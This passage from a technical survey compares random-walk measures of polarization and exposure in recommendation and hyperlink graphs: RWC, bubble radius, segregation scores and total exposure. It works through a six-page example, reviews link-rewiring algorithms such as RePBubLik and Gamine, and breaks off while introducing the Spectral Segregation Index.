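A walk's randomly chosen starting user may already be an influencer. The walk then ends immediately and counts as having stayed on its own side. Preti and colleagues identified this overlap between starting users and influencers as the reason RWC is positive on random graphs with randomly coloured nodes.

The effect is easy to calculate for a graph where every node links to every other node and the two sides have the same size. Let f be the share of each side's nodes that are influencers. A red walk starts at a red influencer with probability f and ends there. Otherwise, it is equally likely to end on either side. The probability that it ends on the red side is therefore

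f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2.

The same holds for blue, so RWC = (1 + f)/2 + (1 + f)/2 − 1 = f. A graph with no division has a score equal to its share of influencers. If 10 percent of the nodes are influencers, the score is 0.1.

This is close to what Preti and colleagues found in the random graphs they also used to test the E-I index. Adaptive RWC, with 10 percent of nodes as influencers, averaged between 0.106 and 0.115, whatever the group sizes. When they excluded influencers from the starting nodes, the bias disappeared. In the six-page example, the same change lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.25. Walks from r2 and r3 end on the red side with probabilities 3/4 and 1/2, or 5/8 on average, and walks from b2 and b3 also end on their own side with an average probability of 5/8.

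Preti and colleagues think nobody noticed the problem earlier because the original study used about ten influencers in networks of thousands, where the overlap is negligible. Their own simulations do not quite fit this explanation. Standard RWC still averaged about 0.08 with ten influencers in 10,000 nodes, although the share of influencers was at most 0.2 percent.

The restarting version of the walk probably accounts for this. It is common to compute it as a form of PageRank whose random jumps always land on the walk's starting side. Most walks then restart many times before they find one of ten influencers, and a noticeable part of the visits that an influencer receives come from walks that happened to restart there. If influencers have m times as many incoming links as the average node, the bias in a random graph is roughly

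(1 − α) / (1 − α + α · m).

With the usual probability α = 0.85 of following a link, this gives 0.08 for m = 2 and 0.06 for m = 3, regardless of graph size. The faster version can therefore have a larger bias than the simulated walks it replaced.

The overlap is only one reason for high scores on random graphs. Salloum and colleagues found much higher scores when METIS chose the sides of each random graph, because the algorithm divides a graph into two fairly separate groups even when it has no real ones. Keeping influencers out of the starting set does not correct this. It also leaves open who the influencers are and how many there should be, so Preti and colleagues dropped them from their replacement score, DSP.

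## Bubble radius and structural bias

RWC gives one number for a whole graph and depends on which users count as influencers. Haddadan and colleagues proposed a measure, the bubble radius, that scores each page separately and doesn't use influencers. A page's bubble radius is the average number of clicks a random walk takes to get from that page to a page of the other colour, counting at most t clicks per walk.

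### The cap on the length of a walk

Let T be the number of clicks a walk from page v takes to first reach a page of the other colour. The bubble radius of v is the expected value of min(t, T), so a walk that crosses on its third click counts as 3, and one that has not crossed after t clicks counts as t.

The cap t is the length of a browsing session. Haddadan and colleagues suggest estimating it from logs of real visits and expect it to stay small even on large sites. A page with no way out has an infinite hitting time but a bubble radius of t, so sums and averages over pages are always finite.

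To calculate the radii, start with a session of one click and lengthen it. If B(v, s) is the radius of v for a session of s clicks, then B(v, 1) = 1 for every page, and

B(v, s) = 1 + Σ p(v, w) · B(w, s − 1),

where the sum runs only over links to pages of v's own colour, because a walk that reaches the other colour has finished. In the six-page example this gives:

| Session length | r1 | r2 | r3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
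|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 click | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 clicks | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 clicks | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 clicks | 3.375 | 3.375 | 2.375 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 2.75 |
| no limit | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The cap shortens long walks most. With t = 4, a walk from r1 takes 1.8 times as many clicks to cross as a walk from b1, instead of three times as many.

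The cap can also change how the pages rank. Page r3 has a longer hitting time than b3 but a smaller radius at t = 4. Half of the walks from r3 cross on the first click and the rest may wander for a long time, while no walk from b3 can cross before its second click. The radii are equal at t = 6, and r3 has the larger one for any longer session. *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses no cap and measures only from harmful videos to neutral ones.

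### Parochial and cosmopolitan pages

Haddadan and colleagues call a page cosmopolitan if its radius is at most 2 and parochial if its radius is at least t/2, though an analyst may choose other thresholds. Pages in between are neither. The structural bias of a graph is the sum of the radii of its parochial pages.

With t = 4, both thresholds equal 2. (Strictly, the definition requires the upper one to be larger, but no page in the example has a radius of exactly 2.) Pages b1 and b2 are cosmopolitan and the other four are parochial, so the structural bias is

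3.375 + 3.375 + 2.375 + 2.75 = 11.875.

This figure depends heavily on the parochial threshold:

| Threshold | Parochial pages | Structural bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | all six | 15.625 |
| 2 | r1, r2, r3, b3 | 11.875 |
| 2.5 | r1, r2, b3 | 9.5 |
| 3 | r1, r2 | 6.75 |
| 3.5 | none | 0 |

The graph is the same in every row. A page just above the threshold adds its whole radius to the sum, while a page just below it adds nothing, so the score jumps whenever a page crosses the threshold. Adding only the part of each radius that exceeds the threshold would remove the jumps.

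A threshold of t/2 also rises with the cap. In the six-page graph, structural bias rises from 11.875 at t = 4 to 13.3 at t = 5, then falls to 8.6 at t = 6. The fall happens only because r3 and b3, each with a radius of 2.94, are just below the new threshold of 3, although longer sessions do make it easier to reach the other side. Structural bias is zero from t = 11 onwards because the threshold keeps rising, while no radius in this graph can exceed the longest hitting time, which is 6. But pages with no route out always have a radius of t, so they stay parochial at any cap.

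A year earlier, Menghini, Anagnostopoulos and Upfal (2020), in *Wikipedia's Network Bias on Controversial Topics*, used "structural bias" differently, to mean an imbalance between the two directions. They take the average chance that one click from a page on side A lands on side B, and the average chance from B to A, then divide the smaller by the larger and subtract the result from 1. In the six-page example, the chances are 1/6 from red to blue and 1/3 from blue to red, so the bias is 1/2. Two sides that rarely link to each other score zero on this measure if their few links are balanced, even though nearly all of their pages would be parochial.

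### What a high radius says about real browsing

People also press the back button, or return to the page where they started and try another link. Haddadan and colleagues proved that even then, it is hard to reach the other colour from a page with a high enough radius. If a reader can go back or start again up to m times, and the radius of the starting page is at least t · (1 − 1/(8m)), the reader has at most a one in four chance of reaching the other colour within t/2 steps.

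In the proof, each walk counts for at most t clicks, so very few walks can be short if the average is close to t. Each attempt then has at most a 1/(4m) chance of crossing within t/2 steps, so the chance that any of m attempts does so is at most 1/4. A matching result covers low radii. If the radius is at most b, the chance of needing more than 4 · b · m steps is at most 1/4. With a radius of 2 and five attempts, that threshold is 40 steps, so this second guarantee is loose.

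Haddadan and colleagues cite the result to justify counting only parochial pages, because they say a walk from one is very unlikely to reach the other colour. But the result guarantees this only if the radius is at least 87.5 percent of t for a reader with one attempt, or 97.5 percent for a reader with five, while a page becomes parochial at 50 percent. In the six-page example with t = 4, page b3 is parochial, yet seven out of eight walks from it reach red within four clicks. The share that reaches the other colour is 69 percent from r3 and 50 percent from r1.

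### Estimating the radius by sampling

An analyst can estimate a radius by running many random walks from the page, stopping each one when it crosses or after t clicks, and averaging their lengths. Haddadan and colleagues worked out how many walks are enough. In a graph with n pages, run at least

(t²/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

walks from each page. The chance that any of the n estimates is wrong by more than ε is then less than δ.

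With session length t = 10, an error of at most half a click and a 5 percent risk of failure, a graph of 1,033 pages needs 4,252 walks per page, and a graph of 20,476 pages needs 5,447. The larger graph has about twenty times as many pages but needs only 28 percent more walks from each, because the number of walks per page grows logarithmically with the number of pages. Session length has a much larger effect, since doubling t quadruples the number of walks.

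Small errors in the radii can still cause large errors in the structural bias. If the threshold is 5 and a page with a true radius of 5.1 is estimated at 4.9, its whole radius drops out of the sum. When the analyst has the complete graph, the step-by-step formula above avoids this problem because it gives exact radii. It takes t passes over the links, or about 1.4 million multiplications for 141,486 links and t = 10, compared with more than 100 million sampled walks. Sampling is more useful when the analyst can follow recommendations on a live site but cannot download all of them.

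### Which links to add

Haddadan and colleagues wanted to help editors who can add only a few links. The most ambitious aim would be to leave no parochial pages of a given colour while adding as few links as possible. They showed that this is at least as hard as set cover, a classic problem in which one must pick as few sets as possible from an overlapping collection so that every item is in at least one chosen set.

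The proof turns any set cover problem into a graph. Each item and each set becomes a red page, and every item links to the sets that contain it. A chain of red pages leads from each set page to the only blue page. With t = 6, the chain lengths can be chosen so that set pages are two clicks from blue and item pages are three. The threshold is 3, so only the item pages are parochial. Adding a link from a set page straight to the blue page brings all the items in that set below the threshold. Bringing every page below the threshold with the fewest links therefore amounts to covering every item with the fewest sets, and no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a constant factor of the optimum for that problem unless P = NP.

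They therefore set an easier task, which is to lower the average radius of the parochial pages as much as possible by adding at most k links. It doesn't matter which page of the other colour a link points to, because a walk ends as soon as it reaches any of them, so the only choice is which pages get the new links.

The RePBubLik algorithm favours central pages because a new link on a page helps both the readers who start there and those whose walks reach it early enough in the session. For each candidate page, the algorithm measures how quickly walks from the other parochial pages of the same colour arrive there, and multiplies this by the probability that a reader would follow the new link. It adds a link on the page with the highest product, recalculates and repeats.

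In the six-page example with t = 4, suppose one red page gets a third link, to a blue page, and readers now follow each of its three links with probability 1/3. Before the link is added, the three red radii sum to 9.125. Placing the link on r1 lowers the sum by 1.57, on r2 by 1.22 and on r3 by 0.90. RePBubLik's formula gives r1 and r3 the same score because both are easy to reach from the other red pages. It does not account for the half of r3's readers who already go to a blue page, which is why a second blue link there lowers the sum by less.

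These links rank differently by structural bias. Adding the link on r1 leaves all three red pages parochial, and the structural bias is 10.3. Adding the link on r3 lowers r3's radius to 1.89, just under the threshold, and the structural bias is 9.1. So the link that shortens journeys less gives the lower structural bias. Haddadan and colleagues avoid this in their budget task by tracking the radii of the pages that were parochial at the start, even after those radii fall below the threshold.

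### Why choosing one link at a time works

New links have diminishing returns, so picking the best link, then the next best, avoids the bad results this method can give when links are useful only in combination. If a walk has already crossed through one new link, a second new link further along its path saves no more clicks. In the example, links on r1 and r2 would save 1.57 and 1.22 clicks separately, or 2.79 in total, but only 2.50 together.

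For problems of this kind, a well-known theorem guarantees that choosing the best link at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the largest possible reduction. *Minimizing Hitting Time between Disparate Groups with Shortcut Edges* (Adriaens, Wang and Gionis, 2023) gives this bound. Haddadan and colleagues print a factor of 1 + 1/e, which would mean 73 percent and is too high. RePBubLik's guarantee is much weaker because its centrality score only approximates the best choice. This guarantee depends on how often a walk returns to its starting page, and is at most about 15 percent of the largest possible reduction.

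Adriaens and colleagues also object to maximising the reduction, because a method that achieves 63 percent of the best reduction may still leave readers far from the best result. If the average journey takes 100 clicks and the best set of new links would cut it to 2, achieving 63 percent of that 98-click reduction leaves an average of about 38, roughly 19 times the optimum. They instead minimise the average hitting time directly, without a cap, and prove that choosing links one step at a time can come as close as one likes to the best result for k links if it may add more than k. To get within 10 percent in a graph of 1,000 pages, the proof allows about 23 times as many links. The objection concerns what one can prove, since the link that reduces the average most at each step also leaves the lowest average.

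Running RePBubLik in full is slow because it recalculates all radii and centralities after adding each link. RePBubLik+, the version used in the experiments, calculates them only once but has no guarantee. To avoid adding too many links to the same few pages, it divides each page's score by one plus the number of new links the page already has.

### Eight graphs from Wikipedia, Amazon and political blogs

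Haddadan and colleagues tested RePBubLik+ on eight graphs. Their threshold for parochial pages was 5 clicks, which implies a cap t of 10 clicks if they kept the threshold at t/2. The colours only label the two sides.

| Graph | Red pages | Blue pages | Links | Links that cross | Parochial red pages | Parochial blue pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: politics | 10,347 | 10,129 | 141,486 | 24% | 26% | 42% |
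| Wikipedia: sociology | 602 | 2,283 | 10,514 | 5% | 91% | 96% |
| Wikipedia: abortion | 208 | 413 | 1,911 | 13% | 86% | 89% |
| Wikipedia: guns | 142 | 118 | 723 | 21% | 83% | 72% |
| Amazon: mathematics and technology | 827 | 566 | 675 | 10% | 91% | 80% |
| Amazon: history of technology and military science | 446 | 405 | 482 | 27% | 58% | 63% |
| Amazon: mathematics and astronomy | 827 | 294 | 680 | 3% | 97% | 95% |
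| Political blogs, 2004 | 545 | 488 | 17,348 | 10% | 88% | 90% |

The guns and politics graphs have similar shares of crossing links but very different shares of parochial pages. If every page had the same chance of crossing at each click, a page would be parochial under a cap of 10 only when that chance was below about 17 percent. In the guns graph, 21 percent of links cross, yet most pages are parochial. Either a few pages hold most of the crossing links, or readers seldom click them, which matters because the Wikipedia graphs weight each link by how often readers followed it. The E-I index would not reflect either pattern.

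The Amazon graphs are harder to interpret. They link each book to similar books, and the mathematics and technology graph has 675 links for 1,393 books, so more than half of the books link to nothing. Adriaens and colleagues found that the largest connected piece of this graph has only 171 books. In several of the smaller graphs, the parochial shares do not match any whole number of pages (no whole number out of 208 pages gives 85.56 percent), so the calculation may have left out some pages, such as those without links.

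Menghini and colleagues assigned the colours of the Wikipedia pages. They picked categories by hand for each side of a topic and took every article in those categories and their subcategories. The two sides are the Democratic and Republican parties in the politics graph, and collectivism and individualism in the sociology graph. A page's colour therefore shows what the page is about, not necessarily what opinion it expresses. An article on a Republican senator has the Republican colour even if it is neutral.

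Menghini and colleagues also kept every article one link away from the coloured ones and treated it as neutral. For abortion, these neutral articles made up 21,800 of the 22,500. Haddadan and colleagues kept only the coloured articles, so a walk cannot leave the topic and come back on the other side. Their radii therefore describe a reader who only follows links between coloured articles, although most links on these pages lead elsewhere.

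### How RePBubLik+ compared with other methods

The experiments added up to 400 links to each graph, or up to 2,000 for the politics and sociology graphs. These additions are a tiny share of all possible links, but 400 is more than half the number of links the guns graph originally had. A new link on a page with d links had a probability of 1/(d + 1).

RePBubLik+ lowered the average radius of the parochial pages faster than the alternatives on most graphs, especially with the first few links, and often left no parochial pages. One alternative, the method that lowers RWC by connecting the best-connected nodes of the two sides, helped at first but then levelled off because it kept adding links to the same popular pages. The Amazon graphs are fragmented, so links in one piece cannot help readers in another. The comparison shows that lowering RWC is a poor way to lower the bubble radius, but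 it does not show that RePBubLik+ would lower RWC better, because every method was scored on the bubble radius.

The other established method was node2vec, which places each page in a 128-dimensional space so that pages with similar neighbourhoods are close together. Haddadan and colleagues trained a classifier on these positions to predict missing links and added the most likely ones. The bubble radii hardly fell, and on some graphs they rose. Similar pages usually have the same colour, so most of the suggested links stayed within a group. Such links can make readers less likely to leave the group. For example, if r3 gained a link to r2, its readers would go to b1 a third of the time instead of half.

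Adding links from randomly chosen parochial pages did surprisingly well, matching RePBubLik+ once the budget was large enough. This baseline still uses the bubble radius to decide which pages are parochial, so more of the benefit may come from identifying those pages than from ranking them by centrality. On the political blogs, choosing at random among the most central tenth of the parochial pages beat RePBubLik+. Haddadan and colleagues attribute this to the blogs forming one connected graph, in which links on central pages can help everyone.

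Adriaens and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on the largest connected pieces of five of these graphs, using uncapped walks from red to blue. RePBubLik+ and their own method performed about equally well, and both beat the RWC-based method and the random baselines. The ranking therefore does not depend on the cap or on the parochial threshold, since this test had no cap and treated every red page as parochial.

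### Assumptions

The bubble radius requires every page to have exactly one of two colours, known in advance and unaffected by the links, so it cannot include neutral pages. Menghini and colleagues classed articles that belonged to both sides as neutral and left them out of the two-colour graphs, although readers may change sides most often on these pages.

It also requires a single session length for everyone. Suppose half of the readers make 2 clicks and the other half make 10. The average radius of r1 over these readers is 3.63, but using the average session of 6 clicks gives 4.28. The second figure is always at least as high, because each extra click adds less to the radius than the one before. When most walks reach the cap, as can happen in large graphs, the radius also stops distinguishing pages that are hard to leave from those that are nearly impossible to leave.

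Structural bias gives every page the same weight, no matter how many people see it. In the six-page example, b3 accounts for 23 percent of the structural bias although no page links to it. An editor who wants to help the largest number of readers would need to weight each page's radius by the number of sessions that begin there.

Finally, a single visit to the other side counts as an escape. A reader who goes from r3 to b1 has escaped after one click, even though half of such readers return to red on the next. Two readers who first cross after the same number of clicks get the same radius, even if one stays and the other sees only one opposing page in a ten-click session.

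## Segregation scores and exposure to harmful content

In *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, Fabbri and colleagues study a problem in which a viewer who lands on a radicalized video may find that most of the videos suggested next are radicalized too. They label every item harmful or neutral. The segregation score of a harmful item is its hitting time to the set of neutral items. Unlike the bubble radius, which treats both groups alike and stops counting after t clicks, this score applies only to harmful items and has no cap on the length of the walk. The score of a graph is the highest score of any harmful item in it.

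The score is meant for sites with fixed-length lists of suggestions, where a suggestion's position alone determines how likely a viewer is to pick it.

### Calculating the scores

Put the transition probabilities between harmful items into a square matrix M_hh. Its rows can add up to less than 1, because it omits clicks that lead to neutral items. Multiplying M_hh by itself i times gives the chance that a walk from u is at v after i clicks and has met only harmful items so far. Adding these chances over every i gives the expected number of visits to v before the walk reaches a neutral item:

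F = I + M_hh + M_hh² + … = (I − M_hh)⁻¹.

The identity matrix I counts the visit at the start. F is the fundamental matrix of an absorbing random walk, one that stops for good when it reaches certain nodes, here the neutral items. A walk makes one click from each harmful item it visits, so adding up a row of F gives the hitting time. If **1** is a column of ones, the column of segregation scores is

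z = (I − M_hh)⁻¹ **1**.

In the six-page example with red as harmful, the scores are the hitting times of 6, 6 and 4 from earlier. The expected visits to each page add up to them:

| Start | Visits to r1 | Visits to r2 | Visits to r3 | Segregation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 6 |
| r2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| r3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 |

The graph's score is 6. A walk visits r3 twice on average, because r3 is the only way out and half of the clicks there lead to blue.

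The inverse exists only if every harmful item has some route to a neutral one. Otherwise the score is infinite. Inverting a large matrix is slow, so Fabbri and colleagues approximated F and z by adding up the series term by term. This sum is finite wherever it stops, even for an item with no route to a neutral one, so a finite published score does not prove that such a route exists.

### Swapping one link

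A site with five slots can't simply add a sixth suggestion. Fabbri and colleagues therefore rewire links instead of adding them as RePBubLik does. A rewiring takes a link from one harmful item to another and points it at a neutral item, in the same position on the list. If u's link to v had probability p, the score of any harmful item h falls by

F(h, u) · z(v) / (1/p + F(v, u)).

The fall is larger when walks from h visit u often and when v is hard to leave. The term F(v, u) corrects for walks that no longer return from v to u.

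Suppose r1's link to r2 points to b1 instead. The score of r1 falls by (2.67 × 6)/(2 + 2) = 4. The three scores become 2, 3 and 2, and the graph's score falls from 6 to 3. If only r2's link to r1 is redirected to b1, the three scores become 3.6, 2.4 and 2.8, and the graph's score falls to 3.6. Changing r1's link lowers the graph's score more because walks from r1 and r3 visit r1 twice as often as r2.

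### Experiments on YouTube and news graphs

Fabbri and colleagues started from 330,925 YouTube videos whose channels other researchers had sorted into categories. They counted "alt-right", "alt-lite" and "intellectual dark web" videos as harmful and the rest as neutral. They kept only videos above a minimum number of views and gave each one a list of 5, 10 or 20 suggestions. For news, they linked each article to the ten articles from the same month that were most similar in meaning, and counted unreliable articles as harmful.

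| Graph | Items | Links per item | Harmful share | Initial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, at least 100,000 views | 31,524 | 5 | 48% | 589 |
| | 31,524 | 10 | 48% | 719 |
| | 31,524 | 20 | 48% | 328 |
| YouTube, at least 10,000 views | 105,143 | 5 | 43% | 598 |
| | 105,143 | 10 | 43% | 718 |
| | 105,143 | 20 | 43% | 331 |
| News, August | 27,286 | 10 | 61% | 89 |
| News, September | 22,296 | 10 | 62% | 30 |
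| News, October | 28,861 | 10 | 61% | 335 |
| News, November | 26,114 | 10 | 65% | 75 |

Linking every harmful item to an unrelated neutral one would lower the scores but ruin the recommendations, so each list had to keep at least 90 percent of its original quality, measured by normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). nDCG adds up the relevance of the items on a list, giving more weight to those near the top, and divides by the same sum for the original list. In a list of five equally relevant videos, a replacement in first place must be at least 64 percent as relevant as the video it replaces, while one in fifth place needs to be only 35 percent as relevant.

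The algorithm finds the best single rewiring, makes it, updates F and z, and repeats. With ten links per video, 50 rewirings lowered the YouTube scores by nearly 80 percent. With five links, the score fell by more than 40 percent within ten rewirings but stopped falling after about 30, because no permitted rewiring could lower it further. On the news graphs, 20 rewirings cut the score by at least 60 percent, and in October four cut it by more than 80 percent.

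Fifty links are about 0.02 percent of the links in the smaller ten-link YouTube graph. The large effect suggests that the highest scores come from a few videos that many walks pass through. The scores of other harmful videos fell too, although the algorithm is designed to lower only the highest score.

An adapted version of RePBubLik lowered the YouTube scores by less and did little better than random choice on the news graphs. It was designed to lower the bubble radii of many pages, so a test on the single worst page puts it at a disadvantage.

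### What a stay of 700 clicks means

A score of 719 means someone who starts at the worst video and clicks at random will watch 719 harmful videos on average before seeing a neutral one. At five minutes a video, that would take 60 hours. TikTok data give a rough sense of how long real sessions are, although TikTok users swipe through a feed instead of choosing from a list. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) found average sessions of eight to nine minutes in the viewing histories of 107 users. *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, found a median video length of 23 seconds in the histories of 100 users, who saw 332 videos a day on average. An eight-minute session therefore fits about 20 videos of median length, and 719 videos would take more than two days of ordinary use.

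The score still gives information about short sessions. Let Z be the graph's score and Q the chance that a walk from the worst item has met only harmful items after t clicks. The first t clicks add at most t to the walk's expected length. A walk that has not escaped by then is at some harmful item, whose own score is at most Z. Hence Z ≤ t + Q · Z, or

Q ≥ 1 − t/Z.

A large fall in the segregation score Z can make little difference to a short session that starts at the worst video. With Z = 719, a viewer who starts there has at least a 97 percent chance of seeing no neutral video in 20 clicks. If rewiring lowers Z by 80 percent, to 144, the chance is still at least 86 percent. With a cap of 20 clicks, the bubble radius of the worst video would be at least 19.4 before the change and at least 17.2 after it.

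The bound applies only to that video. The score does not measure how many viewers start there or how long viewers stay if they start at a typical harmful video.

### Counting total exposure

Like the bubble radius, the segregation score counts a single visit to the other side as an escape. Coupette and colleagues object that sessions continue after that visit. In their example, three harmful and four neutral pages each have three links. If every harmful page links only to neutral pages, all segregation scores are 1, the lowest possible value, wherever the neutral pages link. If the neutral pages link back to the harmful ones, readers go back and forth between the two groups. If they link only to one another, a reader who leaves harmful content never returns.

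They count harmful views over the whole session instead. After each page, the reader stops with probability α, so a session has 1/α pages on average. Each page i has a cost c(i) between 0 (harmless) and 1 (most harmful). The exposure of a starting page v is the expected total cost of the pages in a session that begins there:

e(v) = c(v) + Σ p(v, w) · e(w).

Here the probabilities p(v, w) add up to 1 − α, and the sum includes neutral pages as well as harmful ones. The expected total exposure of the graph is the sum of e(v) over all pages, or **1**ᵀ(I − P)⁻¹c in matrix form, where P holds the transition probabilities between all pages and c holds their costs. The matrix (I − P)⁻¹ is again a fundamental matrix, but walks now end when readers stop instead of at neutral pages. It exists whenever α is above zero.

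In the six-page graph, let each red page count as 1 and each blue page as 0, and let α = 0.2, so that sessions average five pages. The exposures are 4.2 each for r1 and r2, 3.8 for r3, 2.8 each for b1 and b2, and 2.24 for b3, which add up to 20.0 out of a possible 30. The table compares the effects of changing one link.

| Change | Scores of r1, r2, r3 | Worst score | Average score | Total exposure |
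|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 6, 4 | 6 | 5.33 | 20.0 |
| r1 links to b1, not r2 | 2, 3, 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 15.0 |
| r2 links to b1, not r1 | 3.6, 2.4, 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.93 | 17.7 |
| r3 links to b2, not r1 | 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 16.9 |
| b1 links to b3, not r1 | 6, 6, 4 | 6 | 5.33 | 15.0 |

Changing r1 or r3 gives the same worst and average segregation scores, but changing r1 lowers exposure more. Readers who return from blue always arrive at r1, so a way out from that page helps them too. Changing b1 lowers exposure as much as changing r1 does, but it doesn't affect the segregation scores, which cover only the walk up to the first blue page.

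Total exposure also depends on which neutral node is the new target. If r1's link to r2 is redirected to b3 instead of b1, total exposure falls to 13.7, because b3 has no direct link to red. The segregation scores are the same for either target.

Graded costs let a mildly misleading video count for less than an extremist one, but someone has to set them. Coupette and colleagues warn that contrived costs could push users away from content that is unpopular rather than harmful, such as that of a minority.

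### Comparing the two methods

Finding the best set of rewirings is also NP-hard for total exposure, so Coupette and colleagues wrote Gamine, an algorithm that chooses rewirings one at a time. It favours links from often-visited pages to high-exposure pages, and redirects them to low-exposure pages. On YouTube graphs, 100 rewirings halved total exposure while every recommendation list kept at least 95 percent of its original quality.

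They then compared Gamine with their own implementation of Fabbri and colleagues' method. When each list had to keep at least 90 percent of its quality, Gamine did better on total exposure and on the worst segregation score, which it does not aim to lower. The other method stopped early because it found no further improvement. When lists had to keep only half their quality, that method did better on segregation scores and Gamine did better on exposure, sometimes by twice the margin.

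Gamine probably did better under strict quality limits because it had more swaps to choose from. The method of Fabbri and colleagues can only replace harmful suggestions with neutral ones, and few neutral videos are similar enough to a harmful one to meet a strict limit. Gamine can also replace a harmful suggestion with another harmful one that has easier routes out of harmful content, and it often did.

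The worst-case method was also sensitive to small changes in the data. It found 100 rewirings on a graph of 40,415 videos but stopped early on a graph of 150,572 videos. When Coupette and colleagues also labelled anti-feminist videos harmful, it could not lower its score.

The results on news are harder to reconcile. Fabbri and colleagues cut the worst score by at least 60 percent on every news graph, but Coupette and colleagues found that the same method hardly lowered it on theirs, possibly because they used a later release of the news data and divided it differently. Gamine also did less well on news than on YouTube, partly because reliable and unreliable articles link to each other more often and popularity is more even.

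The two measures rank YouTube and news sites in opposite order. Fabbri and colleagues found much higher segregation scores for most YouTube graphs than for the news graphs. With five links per video or article, Coupette and colleagues measured an average exposure per session of 0.8 to 5.8 on their larger YouTube graph and 5.6 to 11.9 on their largest news graph, depending on α, the costs and the click probabilities. When reliable and unreliable articles are closely mixed, a reader leaves unreliable news quickly but also soon returns to it. The comparison between the two papers is only rough because their data and labels differ.

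Later work has also measured exposure across the whole graph. In *Mitigating radicalization in recommender systems by rewiring graph with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Berjawi, Fenza and colleagues score a graph by its users' exposure to radical content and train a program by trial and error to choose which links to change.

### Average and maximum hitting time

Adriaens and colleagues try to lower the maximum hitting time from red to blue, as well as the average. The maximum is the graph-level segregation score without the fixed lists, and it is harder to lower one link at a time. In a path of five pages with links in both directions, where the middle page is blue and the other four are red, the hitting times are 4, 3, 3 and 4. Adding a link from one end to the middle leaves the maximum at 4, because the other end is as far away as before. Adding a link from the other end too lowers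 it to 2. The average falls with each link, from 3.5 to 2.75 to 2.

Fabbri and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in the worst segregation score. When several pages tie for worst, the reduction can be zero until the budget is large enough to help all of them, and working out whether it is large enough is itself a hard problem. Adriaens and colleagues point out that the proof would also work if the score were the length of the longest shortest path to a neutral page. The difficulty comes from guaranteeing a fraction of the reduction in a maximum, not from using random walks.

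Guarantees are possible when the goal is a low maximum instead of a large reduction. Adriaens and colleagues prove two for connected graphs whose links work in both directions. One relies on the maximum being at most 2 · |R|^(3/4) times the average, where |R| is the number of red pages. Adding links that bring the average close to its optimum therefore also limits the maximum, although with 10,000 red pages the bound is 2,000 times the average.

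The other guarantee comes from an algorithm that chooses k red pages so that every red page can reach one of them reasonably fast, then gives each chosen page a link to a blue page. A reader who arrives at a chosen page with d existing links takes the new one with probability 1/(d + 1), and otherwise follows another link and has to come back. The guarantee therefore worsens in proportion to the number of links on the chosen pages, so it is weak when these include pages with many links.

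Neither guarantee carries over directly to recommendation graphs, because their links are one-way and a single red page with no route to blue makes both the average and the maximum infinite.

The tests were more encouraging than the proofs. On the five graphs in Adriaens and colleagues' comparison with RePBubLik+, which had between 25 and 648 red pages, links chosen to lower the average also lowered the maximum. They used small graphs partly because they checked every result by solving the full system of equations. Faster approximations exist for some related averages. *Means of Hitting Times for Random Walks on Graphs* (2024) describes a method that picks important groups of nodes in networks with more than a million nodes.

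### Worst case, average or total

A low average hitting time can hide a small cluster that is hard to leave. Adriaens and colleagues use an example to show that their factor of |R|^(3/4) is unavoidable. In it, a blue page is surrounded by red pages that link only to it, and a chain of red pages leads away to a tightly linked red cluster. With about 10,000 red pages around the blue one, a chain of ten and a cluster of ten, the average hitting time is about 2.7 clicks, but from inside the cluster it is about 1,100. The segregation score would reveal this cluster.

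The worst-case score depends only on the harmful video that is hardest to leave. A site could improve the routes out of 10,000 other harmful videos without changing its score, and one wrongly labelled video can decide the result. The worst case suits an auditor looking for videos that trap viewers, or a rule that no video may keep viewers among harmful content for longer than a set limit. The average is more useful for comparing two sets of links meant to help viewers across the whole site.

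For a fixed set of harmful items, the sum and the average of their segregation scores always rank changes to the graph the same way, because the sum is just the average multiplied by the number of items. Total exposure also includes sessions that start on neutral pages and readers who return to harmful ones, so it suits a platform that wants fewer harmful views overall. Totals grow with the size of the catalogue, so graphs of different sizes need to be compared per page. Neither total shows whether many readers each see a little harmful content or a few see a great deal.

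Total exposure also depends on where sessions begin. Coupette and colleagues count one session from every page, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. In the six-page graph, changing either r1's link or b1's link lowers the total to 15.0. If every reader started at b1, changing r1's link would lower exposure from 2.8 to 2.0, while changing b1's link instead would lower it to 1.33. If every reader started at r1, changing r1's link would lower exposure from 4.2 to 3.0, while changing b1's link instead would lower it only to 3.67.

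## The chance of meeting one's own group

Hitting times, bubble radii and segregation scores all cover a reader's path only until it first reaches the other side. Economists who study residential segregation ask instead how likely people are to meet members of their own group as they move around a city.

### The isolation index

The isolation index is the average share of a group member's neighbours who belong to the same group. To calculate it, one multiplies the share of the group that lives in each area of a city by the group's share of that area's population, then adds up the results. If one area houses 80 red and 20 blue people and another houses 20 red and 80 blue, the index for red is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

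The isolation index depends on where the area boundaries are drawn. *A Measure of Segregation Based on Social Interactions* (Echenique and Fryer, 2007) shows a city whose index is 0.5 with vertical boundaries and 1 with horizontal ones, although no household moves. Smaller areas do not solve the problem, because the index is 1 in any city where every household has its own area. In a recommendation graph, each page is like a household with its own area. It has one colour and the index ignores links, so the index is 1 for both groups in the six-page graph.

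### The Spectral Segregation Index

Echenique and Fryer measured segregation using a network of contacts instead of areas. They wanted a household in the middle of a large black district of Detroit to score higher than one near the edge, even if both have only black neighbours. They therefore required a person's score to rise with the scores of their contacts.

Let r(v, w) be the share of v's time spent with w, and keep only the ties within one group. The score of v is

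s(v) = (1/S) · Σ r(v, w) · s(w),

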